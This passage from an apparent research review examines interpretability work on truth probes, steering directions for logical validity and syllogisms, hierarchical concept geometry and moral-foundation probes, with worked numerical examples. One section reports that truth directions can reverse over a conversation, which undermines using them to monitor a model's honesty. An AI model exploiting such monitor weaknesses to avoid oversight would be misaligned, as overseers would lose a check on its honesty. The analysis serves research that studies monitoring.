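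A probe could also pass such tests by reacting to the added "not" and ignoring its meaning. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) checked this for contrast-consistent search in 16 models of up to 9 billion parameters, using pairs of harmful and harmless statements. One measure is the probability of accepting both statements plus the probability of rejecting both, so lower values mean more consistency. If a probe gives 85% to one statement and 88% to its opposite, the measure is 0.77, and if it gives 92% and 14%, it is 0.20. The paper also replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". This made scores less consistent in the models where they had been consistent, so those models' probes were responding to negation itself. However, the statements were about contested social matters, so a direction for what is acceptable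 to say would explain the results as well as a direction for truth.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues raised a more general problem in 2023. Features other than truth can satisfy contrast-consistent search equally well. Suppose each prompt mentions what a character called Alice thinks. A probe that gives 1 to whichever statement agrees with Alice and 0 to its negation has a loss of exactly zero, even if Alice is always wrong. Labels help only if the data include cases where Alice is wrong.

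Schouten and colleagues reply that an accidental correlate of truth should not respond sensibly to premises. In the picture dataset, for example, the wording of a hypothesis alone can predict fairly often whether it is true. If a probe had learned only those patterns, its output should not change when a premise is added, yet the outputs of some probes trained on hypotheses alone did change in the right direction. This reply answers the objection about wording but not the one about Alice, because a probe that tracks what someone in the text accepts will also respond to premises.

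A direction for "the text treats this as settled" would be enough for the premise claim, because a premise need not be true. Mistaking such a direction for truth would matter more for a lie detector. Word overlap is a more damaging alternative explanation, because it can connect "water" with "wet" without any inference.

### Changes of task, format and conversation

Most of the newer tests check whether a truth direction found in one setting works in another. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the more favourable results. Consistent truth directions appeared only in some models, mainly the more capable ones, but probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical transformations of those statements, question answering and information given in the prompt.

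Poulis and colleagues found that truth probes generalize less well when judging a statement takes several steps. A probe trained on single facts, such as "The city of Paris is in France", still worked on negations and on pairs of facts joined by "and", but did much worse on "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". Training on lists of two cities barely helped. That probe scored 0.57 on lists of five, where 0.5 is chance, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The information was therefore present, but along a different direction. Probes had similar difficulty with arithmetic involving several operations. This makes it harder to follow an axiom through a chain of reasoning, because the direction that marks the axiom as accepted may not be the one that marks a distant conclusion.

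When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the truth directions in some layers turned almost at right angles to the original ones. Prompts usually state an axiom without asking the model to judge it, so a direction fitted to judged statements could miss the axiom. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions, and adding the question made some probes carry over better. The researchers tested models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, so larger models may differ, and they did not examine the models' answers. They also cite work by Zhuofan Ying and colleagues, who found that probes carry over less well between empirical, logical and fictional truths. A direction fitted to facts about cities may therefore not reliably show whether a model accepts an axiom of logic.

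Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured how far supporting text rotates a truth direction in *How Context Shapes Truth*. For each statement, they asked a model to support it in one prompt and refute it in another, then subtracted the activations for the false response from those for the true one. They did this with and without a relevant passage and computed the angle between the two resulting vectors. In all four models, the angle was close to 90 degrees in early layers and fell sharply in the middle layers, but never reached zero. It was larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training.

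This angle probably does not measure truth. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement reverses both vectors, which leaves the angle between them unchanged, so the result does not depend on which statements are true. The angle instead describes how a passage changes the difference between preparing to support a claim and preparing to refute it. That difference might still matter for premises, since it concerns a model's stance towards a statement.

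In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on yes-or-no questions, mainly using the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of the real answer to every question. After a few exchanges, false answers lay nearer the "factual" end of the probes' truth direction than true ones. The probes might have been detecting the answer expected of the model, so the researchers trained new probes that also had to work on opposite day.

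The new probes also flipped, but only on some topics. When the researchers replayed a conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness, the probes at first scored denying subjective experiences as more "factual" than claiming them, and by the end the order had reversed. Scores for questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum changed little. Gemma had not written the model's side of the replayed conversation, but a live conversation with Gemma had a similar effect. The change was much weaker when the prompt contained a science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction.

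These reversals are a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the direction to monitor a model's honesty. They would be alarming if the direction marked what is true of the world, but they are less surprising if it marks what has been accepted in the conversation. A premise needs this flexibility. It also needs the weaker response to a story, since a reader of a story about flying penguins should not conclude anything about real ones. But the flexibility makes interventions harder to interpret. Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along the same direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation. A shift meant to make the model treat "every bird can fly" as false might therefore do something else ten exchanges later, and researchers would have to fit the direction again at the point where the model uses the axiom. Schouten and colleagues fitted theirs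 to prompts that contained premises, so this difficulty doesn't undo their result, but it limits how far the result can be extended beyond short science questions and a model from 2023.

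## Directions and subspaces for logical form

A truth direction can mark each premise of an argument as accepted, but whether a conclusion follows also depends on how the statements fit together. "Every bird can fly, Tweety is a bird, so Tweety can fly" has the same form as "Every metal conducts electricity, tin is a metal, so tin conducts electricity". If a model represented that form independently of subject matter, its activations would contain something close to Carroll's statement C, which could help with inference but would not be enough for it.

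Several groups have recently reported directions or subspaces for logical reasoning, mainly on the evidence that steering along them makes models solve more problems. Such a result has at least three possible explanations. The steering vector might put the model into a general reasoning mode, for example by making it work more carefully. It might also represent a particular form of argument, or one particular axiom.

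These readings lead to different predictions. A reasoning mode should help with arguments of many forms. A representation of form should be the same for arguments about birds and arguments about metals, but should differ between modus ponens and modus tollens, although both are valid. A vector for "every bird can fly" should change what the model concludes about Tweety but not what it concludes about tin.

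### Proofs in words and in symbols

Fang, Thai and Lei (2026), in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, looked for logic in a model's activations by writing each proof in both English and symbols. Their opening example uses the axiom about birds. In English, the proof is that Tweety is a bird, all birds can fly, and therefore Tweety can fly. In symbols, it is bird(tweety), ∀x (bird(x) → can_fly(x)), can_fly(tweety), where ∀x means "for every x". The two versions have the same logic but different grammar, so whatever their activations have in common might represent the logic.

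For the English and symbolic versions of each problem, the researchers averaged one layer's residual stream over the tokens of the proof. A thousand problems gave them two lists of a thousand vectors, paired by problem. They reduced the number of dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and kept enough directions to preserve 98% of the variation. They then used canonical correlation analysis to find a direction a for the English vectors x and a direction b for the symbolic vectors y that made a·x and b·y as strongly correlated as possible across problems. The method also finds further pairs of directions, and the researchers kept 32 pairs in total. The English directions span a 32-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, which they call the logical subspace.

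Correlation only detects things that vary together, so the method can't find anything that is the same in every proof. Suppose three problems have the English states (1, 5), (2, 5) and (3, 5) and the symbolic states (5, 2), (5, 4) and (5, 6), where the 5 stands for the form and the other number for the subject. After we subtract the averages, the English states are (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the symbolic states are (0, −2), (0, 0) and (0, 2). The form is now 0 in every state, so the method finds only the subject, which is perfectly correlated across the two versions.

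This is a concern for PrOntoQA, one of the problem sets Fang and colleagues used. All its proofs have five steps and concern made-up creatures such as wumpuses, so they probably differ more in their creatures and properties than in their form. Besides their logic, the two versions of a proof share the same names and end with the same English sentence giving the answer, such as "The query is True."

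The researchers' own measurements suggest that the subspace contains a lot of information about subject matter. They calculated what fraction of each token vector's squared length lies inside it. Words for individuals and concepts had the highest fractions. Quantifiers and negations, which largely determine the form of a syllogism, had lower fractions, but these were clearly above zero, and some of the 32 directions responded mainly to quantifiers and negations. The subspace therefore probably contains some information about form, mixed with information about content.

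To steer a model, Fang and colleagues used the formula

h′ = h + λ|h| · Ph/|Ph|,

where h is the state of a token, |h| is its length, and Ph is the part of h that lies in the subspace. They applied it in one layer while the model wrote out its reasoning, with λ between 0.02 and 0.14.

Suppose the subspace is the first axis of a plane and λ is 0.1. The state (3, 4) has length 5, so it becomes (3.5, 4), and (−3, 4) becomes (−3.5, 4). The push is a tenth of the state's length however little of the state lies in the subspace, so (0.01, 5) becomes about (0.51, 5). The formula amplifies whatever the subspace already contains, whether that is a correct step, a mistake or noise. It adds no axiom, so it cannot supply "every bird can fly" if neither the prompt nor the model's weights have done so.

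The researchers tested five models of about 3 to 13 billion parameters on four sets of problems. In all 20 combinations of model and problem set, steering was more accurate than greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token, by 1.6 to 11.0 percentage points. Two standard techniques often did better than steering. One puts three worked examples in the prompt. The other, self-consistency, has the model solve the problem several times (here three) and takes the most common answer. At least one of them beat steering in 13 of the 20 combinations, while steering beat both in six and tied for first in one. On one version of the ProofWriter problems, steering raised the accuracy of Phi-3-mini from 51.1% to 56.1%, but three worked examples raised it to 73.9%.

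Steering uses less compute than either technique and can add to their gains. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, self-consistency alone scored 79.0% on PrOntoQA, and adding steering raised the score to 81.0%.

Steering may raise accuracy by stopping the model from repeating itself. On PrOntoQA problems that Llama got wrong without steering, its reasoning was almost ten steps shorter on average with steering. In one example, the unsteered model reached the key fact and then kept repeating that it could not conclude anything. Fang and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it did not arrive within 1,024 tokens, so breaking such loops would by itself raise accuracy.

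A better reasoning mode would also explain how the subspace transfers. The subspace learned from PrOntoQA improved accuracy by 2.6 to 4.4 points on LogiQA 2.0, which draws on Chinese civil service examinations, but made almost no difference on a test of common sense. The examination questions don't involve PrOntoQA's invented creatures, such as wumpuses, so the gain can't come from amplifying that subject matter. It is also unlikely to come from one form of argument, since the questions involve many.

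Averaging over a whole proof also discards the order of its steps. An alternative is to study the path of the state from step to step. If the states after three steps are s₁, s₂ and s₃, the velocity is first s₂ − s₁ and then s₃ − s₂, and the change in velocity measures how the path bends. A proof about birds might pass through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and one about metals through (10, 10), (11, 10) and (11, 11). The states are far apart, but the velocities are the same, because subtraction removes anything that the subject adds equally to every state. However, two paths might also bend the same way because both proofs introduce their last step with "therefore", so paths with the same shape need not reflect the same logic.

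### When a plausible conclusion looks valid

People and language models both tend to judge an argument valid when its conclusion is plausible, which psychologists call a content effect. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, traced the effect in language models to the angle between the directions for validity and plausibility.

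They gave ten models syllogisms in which validity and plausibility did not match. One was "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Some dogs are cats." The conclusion is false, but it follows from the premises. In a separate task, the models judged whether such conclusions were true in the real world, without seeing any premises.

The validity vector v is the difference between the model's mean state when it is about to answer "valid" and its mean state when it is about to answer "invalid". The plausibility vector p is the same difference for "true" and "false". In late layers, adding or subtracting v reversed nearly all verdicts about validity, and adding or subtracting p reversed nearly all verdicts about truth.

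The two vectors also point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the two models the researchers examined most closely, the cosine similarity between v and p was between 0.48 and 0.64. For comparison, they computed vectors for whether a request is harmless and for whether one category is broader than another. The similarity of these vectors to v was between −0.17 and 0.13.

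A small example shows how such an angle could produce content effects. Let v be (1, 0) and p be (0.6, 0.8), with a similarity of 0.6. Suppose a valid argument adds 0.4v to the state and an invalid one subtracts it. A plausible conclusion adds p and an implausible one subtracts it. The model answers "valid" if the state's score along v is positive. The last column of the table gives the accuracy that Bertolazzi and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-32B when it answered without writing out its reasoning.

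| Argument | Score along v | Verdict in the example | Accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 | valid (right) | 100% |
| Valid, implausible | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | invalid (wrong) | 61% |
| Invalid, plausible | −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2 | valid (wrong) | 68% |
| Invalid, implausible | −0.4 − 0.6 = −1.0 | invalid (right) | 98% |

The researchers measured the content effect by averaging two differences in accuracy, one between the two kinds of valid argument and one between the two kinds of invalid argument. For Qwen2.5-32B, the average is (0.39 + 0.31)/2, or about 0.35.

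As expected if the vectors overlap in this way, moving a state along p changed the verdict about validity in some late layers of almost every model. Moving a state along v changed the verdict about truth. Across models and prompts, an increase of 0.1 in the similarity of v and p was associated with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect.

But the angle between v and p doesn't fully explain the content effect. When Qwen2.5-32B wrote out its reasoning first, its content effect fell from 0.35 to 0.10, and the other models generally improved too, yet the similarity between v and p did not change significantly. Written reasoning may instead strengthen the contribution from logic. If logic adds or subtracts 1.0v in the example instead of 0.4v, the four scores become 1.6, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.6, and every verdict is right even though the angle is the same.

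Neither vector represents the form of an argument. The vector v represents a verdict, and it can't indicate a syllogism's type because the researchers averaged over valid syllogisms of every type. It may also partly represent the words of the answer, since the researchers took the states just before the model answered, and "valid" and "true" have similar meanings. One could test this by having the model answer with arbitrary letters that change from prompt to prompt.

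The content effect matters for testing whether an axiom can serve as a premise, because interesting axioms are often false. For example, "every bird can fly" and "Pingu is a penguin and so a bird" imply that Pingu can fly. A model might represent the axiom, derive this conclusion and still call the argument invalid because the conclusion is implausible. Rejecting the argument is therefore weak evidence that the axiom was not available as a premise.

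Bertolazzi and colleagues also reduced the effect by steering. They subtracted the average state in the truth task from the average state in the validity task, and added 1.5 times the difference while the model judged validity. In Qwen2.5-32B, this lowered the content effect from 0.35 to 0.07. Accuracy only rose from 81.6% to 82.2%, so the model made almost as many mistakes, but they were spread more evenly over plausible and implausible conclusions. Because the added vector was the same for every argument, it can't have carried information about which ones were valid. It may have made the model treat the prompt more as a question about logic and less as a question about facts.

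### Steering the verdict on syllogisms

Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, tried to make smaller models judge syllogisms by their form. They built over 16,000 arguments from 24 patterns, such as "All A are B, all B are C, so all A are C", replacing the letters with nouns like "apples" and "edible fruits". Their steering vector was the average state when a model judged validity correctly minus the average when it judged wrongly. They added a multiple α of this vector to the last token's state.

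This worked very well in some models. The accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B rose from 58.2% to 73.6%, and its content effect, on a somewhat different measure, fell from 44.0 to 6.4 points. But the best value of α was −0.9 for this model, and it was also negative for Qwen 2.5 7B. The vector runs from wrong judgements to right ones, so a negative multiple pushes the model towards the states in which it had judged wrongly.

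Valentino and colleagues found that negative values of α generally improved accuracy on valid arguments, while positive values improved it on invalid ones. The vector therefore seems to affect which answer the model favors, "valid" or "invalid", more than how well it reasons. A model that answers "invalid" too often will become more accurate if pushed towards "valid", even if its reasoning doesn't improve.

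With no examples in the prompt, two of the eight models did not improve at any single value of α. For these models, the researchers chose the sign of α separately for each argument. They found the labelled training arguments whose activations were most similar to the new argument's, and pushed the answer towards the majority label. Llama 3.2 3B went from 77.8% to 92.6%. This method in effect classifies the argument and then makes the model give the classifier's answer. Its success shows that the activations encoded validity but that this information did not fully control the model's answer.

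Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?*, applied a similar approach to syllogisms in English and nine other languages, from German and Chinese to Swahili and Telugu. They trained a linear probe to recognise valid arguments from activations, using only English. If the probe classed a new argument as valid, they moved its state a towards C, the average state for valid arguments that the model had judged correctly:

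a′ = a + α(C − a).

If the probe classed it as invalid, they used the average for invalid arguments. The table gives average accuracy over the nine non-English languages.

| Model | Without steering | With steering | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 65.3% | 83.4% | 87.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.4% | 82.3% | 91.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.1% | 71.6% | 80.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.6% | 77.0% | 82.7% |

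Steering was never more accurate than the probe. In English, both reached 97.3% accuracy with Qwen. Maraia and colleagues acknowledge that the probe limits the final accuracy, and they describe their methods as amplifying an ability the model already has.

The probe's results are more informative than the steering results. Trained on English arguments, the probe correctly classified between 81% and 92% of arguments in languages outside its training data. This would be hard to explain if it had learned only English words or phrasing, so validity must have a similar place in the activations across languages. The result is good evidence that these models encode the validity of familiar syllogisms, but it doesn't show that they represent each form separately, because the probe sorts all 24 patterns into the same two classes.

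If steering strengthened a form of argument or a general reasoning mode, it should also help with other problems that need that form or mode. Valentino and colleagues tested three of their steered models on PrOntoQA. Llama 3.2 1B improved from 49.6% to 53.6% and Qwen 2.5 7B from 53.6% to 56.4%, but Gemma 2 9B fell from 62.2% to 52.2%. None of the three improved on Rulebreakers, which tests whether models detect cases where formal logic and sensible inference diverge. We would expect mixed results like these if steering pushed models towards one verdict, because such a push helps or hurts depending on which answer the model already favours.

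### Replacing the nouns with letters

Removing the content is a more direct way to look for logical form. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) paired each syllogism in ordinary words with a version in letters, so that "All flowers need water" became "All X need Y". They trained a small network, called an Abstractor, to predict a state for a lettered version from the state for the worded one.

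When the model judges a new syllogism, it processes the text twice. The first pass gives the state of the last token, from which the Abstractor predicts a target â. In the second pass, the researchers blend that target into the states of the syllogism's tokens,

a′ = (1 − α)a + αâ,

in several middle layers, with α increasing towards the end of the text. Each argument therefore gets its own target, unlike in methods that add one fixed vector.

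Each model's score is its accuracy multiplied by one minus a bias gap, which is the difference in accuracy between arguments where logic and plausibility agree and arguments where they conflict. For example, suppose a model gets 90% of the first kind right and 70% of the second, with equally many of each. Its overall accuracy is 80% and its gap is 0.2, so its score is 80 × 0.8 = 64.

Steering raised the average score of six models in English from 58.1 to 97.0. The Abstractors had trained only on English, but they also raised the average from 47.8 to 85.6 in six widely used languages and from 52.0 to 68.4 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. When models wrote out their reasoning instead, they averaged only 72.0 in English, although the researchers tested this less fully. Fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, did about as well as steering.

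This study comes closest to isolating form because its targets come from lettered syllogisms. If an Abstractor only removed the content, a model should judge worded syllogisms about as accurately as it judges lettered ones. But in English, the steered accuracy was higher, at 1.04 to 1.17 times the accuracy on lettered syllogisms. Maraia and colleagues suggest that the Abstractor also reduces noise in the state.

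An Abstractor could also succeed by learning to predict a typical "valid" or "invalid" state, because of how it was trained. The researchers pulled each prediction towards a lettered syllogism with the same validity and pushed it away from one with the opposite validity. The syllogism with the same validity was normally the argument's own lettered version, but if the model had misclassified that version, they used another that it had classified correctly, if necessary with a different form. The test does not rule out this explanation, because the researchers balanced validity when they divided the data but did not hold back whole patterns. An Abstractor that had learned to separate form from content should also work on patterns missing from its training.

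Accuracy on general knowledge questions fell as the researchers increased the steering. It also fell, though by less, on questions about abstract algebra and formal logic, so the steering did not improve logical thinking in general.

Even a perfect Abstractor would not produce a vector for an axiom, because turning "every bird can fly" into "every A is B" removes what distinguishes it from "every fish can swim". A model whose state contained only the lettered version could judge whether the argument was valid, but could not work out from that state what Tweety can do.

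### Deduction, induction and abduction

In *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang and Lei (2026) extracted one vector each for deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction derives what must be true if the premises are, induction generalises from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation of an observation.

They used a different dataset for each kind of reasoning and gave the model each problem under two prompts, one designed to help it succeed and one to make it fail. When both prompts had the intended effect, they averaged the activations over each of the two responses. They trained a linear probe to distinguish successful responses from failed ones and used its weights as the reasoning vector.

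Steering along the vector for deduction raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on deductive problems from 49.0% to 55.2%. Accuracy rose less in the other models, from 56.9% to 57.3% in Gemma-2-9B and from 56.1% to 57.6% in GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers excluded responses that never reached an answer, so part of any change could come from a difference in which problems were counted.

The three vectors were almost at right angles to one another. Wang and Lei conclude that models represent the three kinds of reasoning separately, and contrast this with theories that human reasoning draws on shared mental operations. But vectors with thousands of entries are usually almost at right angles unless something makes them similar. With 4,096 entries, the width of Llama's residual stream, two random vectors typically have a cosine similarity of about ±1/√4096, or ±0.016. The datasets also differ in subject and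 in the kind of answer they require, which could separate the vectors even if the reasoning were the same.

They then adjusted the vectors to be more alike, with a second constraint keeping each one close to features associated with its own kind of reasoning. This raised Llama's deductive accuracy slightly further, to 56.5%.

The original vectors also helped Llama with arithmetic word problems. It solved 76.3% without steering, and 78.3%, 77.8% and 78.2% with the vectors for deduction, induction and abduction, respectively. Vectors for distinct forms of inference should not all help about equally with the same problems, so these more likely represent a general tendency to produce more successful responses, or whatever the helpful prompts had in common. Deduction is also too broad to count as one form of argument, since it includes modus ponens, modus tollens and every valid syllogism.

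### Comparisons with random directions

Adding almost any vector to the residual stream will change some of a model's answers. The vector could break a loop or correct a tendency to say "invalid" too often. Researchers can check whether a particular direction matters by testing whether random vectors of the same length work as well.

Of the six papers, only Fang and colleagues' includes a comparison with random directions among its main steering results. They tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on PrOntoQA. Moderate steering along the learned subspace improved accuracy, and steering in reverse reduced it sharply. Random directions brought no consistent gain and often reduced accuracy. So, at least in that model, the gain didn't come merely from disturbing the activations.

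But a random subspace differs from the learned one in other ways besides lacking logic. In a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, a random 32-dimensional subspace contains on average less than 1% of a state's squared length, so the formula mostly amplifies small, meaningless components. Canonical correlation instead picks directions in which the states vary systematically from problem to problem. A fairer comparison would use another subspace with systematic variation, such as one fitted to the names and concepts in the proofs but not to their logic. If amplifying that subspace helped just as much, there would be no reason to call the original one logical.

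The missing comparison matters less for Bertolazzi and colleagues, because random vectors are unlikely to reverse nearly every verdict in the intended direction. It matters more for Wang and Lei, some of whose gains are under one percentage point. It also matters for Valentino and colleagues, who report the best multiple between −3 and 3. A random vector given the same choice of multiples might also move a biased model towards the answer it gives too rarely.

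## The geometry of concepts and moral principles

A model needs axioms with content, such as "every mammal is an animal" or "harming people is wrong", as well as logical form. Researchers have looked for conceptual and moral content mainly by fitting a vector to each concept and measuring the angles between the vectors.

### Mammals and animals

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, worked out how a hierarchy of concepts should appear in a language model. Their theory concerns the last step, which turns the final state x into token probabilities. Every token y has a fixed output vector g(y), and its probability is proportional to e^(x·g(y)). They treat a concept as a set of tokens, so "mammal" is the set of tokens such as "dog", "cats" and "Tiger". One concept falls under another if its set is a subset of the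 other's.

Adding a vector for "animal" to the state should make animal words more probable. It should not change the odds between mammal words and bird words, or it would be partly a vector for mammals or birds. The addition changes the score of each token by ℓ·g(y), where ℓ is the "animal" vector, so this number has to be the same for every animal word. "Cat" must be exactly as much an animal as "dog". With a suitable choice of origin, the number is zero for all other words. Park and colleagues then set the vector's length so that

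ℓ·g(y) = |ℓ|² if y has the attribute, and 0 if it does not.

Suppose the only words are "dog", "eagle" and "oak", with output vectors (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2). The vector for "mammal" is then (2, 0, 0), the one for "bird" is (0, 2, 0), and the one for "animal" is (1, 1, 0). Adding the "animal" vector raises the scores of "dog" and "eagle" by 2 each and doesn't change the score of "oak".

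Subtracting "animal" from "mammal" gives (1, −1, 0), which is at right angles to "animal". Park and colleagues prove that this holds whenever one concept z falls under another concept w:

ℓ_w·(ℓ_z − ℓ_w) = 0.

The vector for the narrower concept is the vector for the broader one plus a perpendicular vector. The order matters, because swapping the two concepts in the example gives a dot product of 2 − 4 = −2 instead of zero. The geometry therefore distinguishes "every mammal is an animal" from "every animal is a mammal", which a plain sum of concept vectors cannot do.

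To test this on real models, the researchers first "whitened" the output vectors: they subtracted the average and rescaled the vectors so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction. They took their concepts from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into a hierarchy, and kept the 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts that had at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma-2B. For each concept, they fitted a vector to 70% of the words and tested it on the held-out 30%. The theory predicts a score of 1 for words with the attribute and 0 for others. The held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out words scored close to 0. Results for Llama-3-8B were similar.

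They also report that adding the vector for a broad contrast, such as plant against animal, changed the odds between plants and animals but not the odds within narrower contrasts, such as mammal against bird. This is a limited test of a running model, because the change in the odds depends only on the added vector and the output vectors and can be calculated without giving the model any text. The output vectors are weights, and the experiment doesn't show that a model ever puts the "animal" vector into its residual stream. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method also requires each concept to be a single token, which excludes "Babe Ruth is a baseball player", and proposes a linear method that works in the intermediate layers.

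### Bleggs and lants

The example with three words used no facts about animals. The word vectors were at right angles, and any way of sorting the words into categories would have given the same result. This is the main objection in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In its example, the vocabulary is the first six letters of the alphabet, a, b and c are "bleggs", and a is also a "lant". If the letters have perpendicular vectors of length one, the vector for "blegg" is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0) and the one for "lant" is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Multiplying "blegg" by the difference between them gives ⅓ − ⅓ = 0, as the theorem requires, though the categories are meaningless. (The post adds the three letters' vectors instead of averaging them, which would give −2, but the average is what Park and colleagues' definition calls for, and with it the objection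 works.)

Whitening makes output vectors more nearly perpendicular to each other. Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so their vectors can't all be perpendicular, but in a space that large even random vectors come close. The post recreated the original plots using emotions, categories of random objects, and untrained output vectors. All of them looked much like the plots for animals.

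However, chance alone would not produce the pattern in the theorem. Suppose w and z are unrelated vectors of equal length at right angles. Then w·(z − w) = −|w|², and z − w is √2 times as long as w. The cosine between w and z − w is therefore −1/√2, or about −0.71, which corresponds to an angle of 135 degrees rather than the theorem's 90 degrees. In his reply on the forum, Park reported that the cosines were not zero when he paired concepts with random parents. He also objected that the plot for emotions had not used a fitted vector for joy. When he fitted both vectors, the cosine between "sadness" and "sadness minus joy" was 0.68, so the two were far from perpendicular.

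Putting one set of words inside another does produce the pattern, even if the sets are arbitrary. With shuffled output vectors, a child concept might in effect contain "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its parent those three plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". Park found right angles here too. As with the bleggs, the same words help to determine both vectors, so he and his colleagues fitted the parent and child vectors to different words. The right angles then disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones. This is their best evidence that meaning contributes to the pattern, because a "mammal" vector fitted to some words can match an "animal" vector fitted to others only if the two groups of words have something in common.

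The hierarchy among concepts may arise simply because related words appear in similar texts. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives it from how often words occur near one another. The paper predicts that the main directions of variation among word vectors will separate broad branches of WordNet first and then finer ones. This held for both word2vec, an older method that learns a word's vector from its neighbours in text, and large language models. If this explanation is right, the hierarchy doesn't need exact right angles. Models may still learn which things are animals, since people write about dogs and other animals together partly because dogs are animals. But the geometry could reflect either an axiom or just a strong association.

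Park and colleagues found a relation between concepts. In their theory, "every mammal is an animal" is a fact about two vectors, and no single vector stands for it. Both vectors are fixed in the weights, so a prompt asking the model to suppose that some mammals are not animals can't remove the relation. The relation works somewhat like an inference, because any push towards mammal words is also a push towards animal words. But it concerns which word comes next, not what is true. After "A dog is not a", a model may well predict "cat" without taking dogs to be cats.

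### Days of the week on a circle

*The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026), by the interpretability research company Goodfire, argues that many concepts lie on curves and surfaces rather than along straight directions. It cites evidence that the days of the week and the months of the year form loops in language models, while the years of history form a smooth curve. Its explanation for the months is that January is close to both February and December in the models' training text, and a circle preserves both relationships.

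Suppose the seven days lie on a circle of radius 1, each 51.4 degrees counterclockwise from the last, with Monday at (1, 0). Thursday is then at about (−0.90, 0.43). Steering a state from Monday to Thursday in a straight line takes it through (0.05, 0.22) at the halfway point, close to the centre, where there is no day. Halfway along the circle, the state would instead be between Tuesday and Wednesday, still at distance 1 from the centre.

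A fixed steering vector does no better. The vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.22), well outside the circle and still closer to Thursday than to any other day. So "the next day" is a rotation by 51.4 degrees on this circle, not a direction.

Goodfire demonstrated the problem on a much simpler network, which it trained to predict pictures of a car in a valley. The network's states for different car positions formed a curve. When the researchers moved the state along the curve, the predicted car moved smoothly up and down the hill, but when they moved it in a straight line, the picture became garbled or the car jumped to another place.

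Sarfati and colleagues, whose work Goodfire cites, report a similar result in a language model. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random whole numbers and treated its predictions for the next number as its estimate of their average and spread. The model's state moved along one curve as the average changed and along another as the spread changed. Pushing the state in a straight line from one average to another also increased the predicted spread, while following the curve left the spread about the same. Adding a shift along one curve to a shift along the other gave a poor match for states in which both the average and the spread had changed a lot. The researchers call these shapes belief manifolds, a manifold being a smooth curve or surface. The model computes such a belief from its prompt and uses it to make its prediction, which makes the belief more like a premise than the word vectors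 are, but it is an estimate of a quantity and not a general statement.

On the manifold view, an axiom about days would be a constraint on the shape. "Every seven days the same day comes round" holds because seven steps of about 51.4 degrees make a full turn. If the days lay along a straight line instead, the day after Sunday would be an eighth point. No vector represents this axiom, and no part of the state marks whether it is in force. The axiom resembles the rule that, as Wright noticed, had no state of its own. A layer that rotates states by the correct angle would produce results consistent with the axiom in every calculation about days, but a model with only this layer could not evaluate the axiom, treat it as doubtful, or reason about an eight-day week. If all conceptual axioms took this form, they would work as rules of inference and not as premises.

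The disagreement with the linear view is limited. A circle lies in a plane, so two directions are enough to locate any day, and Goodfire itself describes linear methods as "surprisingly powerful". The choice matters more when researchers search for concepts without knowing what to look for. A popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many directions. Goodfire applied it to a curve on which words are arranged by how well they rhyme with "-ore". The directions it found had labels such as 'Words beginning with "Hor"', which did not indicate that the curve as a whole represented rhyme. A similar search might find one direction for flying sparrows and another for flying parrots, and miss whatever they had in common.

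### Probes for moral foundations

A further difficulty with moral axioms is that a model can represent that a text is about harm without representing that harm is wrong. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied the categories of moral foundations theory, which holds that human moral judgement draws on six innate concerns: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each category, he used 40 moral sentences, each paired with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. He trained a probe on 32 of the pairs to tell the moral sentences from the neutral ones, using activations averaged over each sentence. The models were OLMo-2 with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and a related model, OLMoE.

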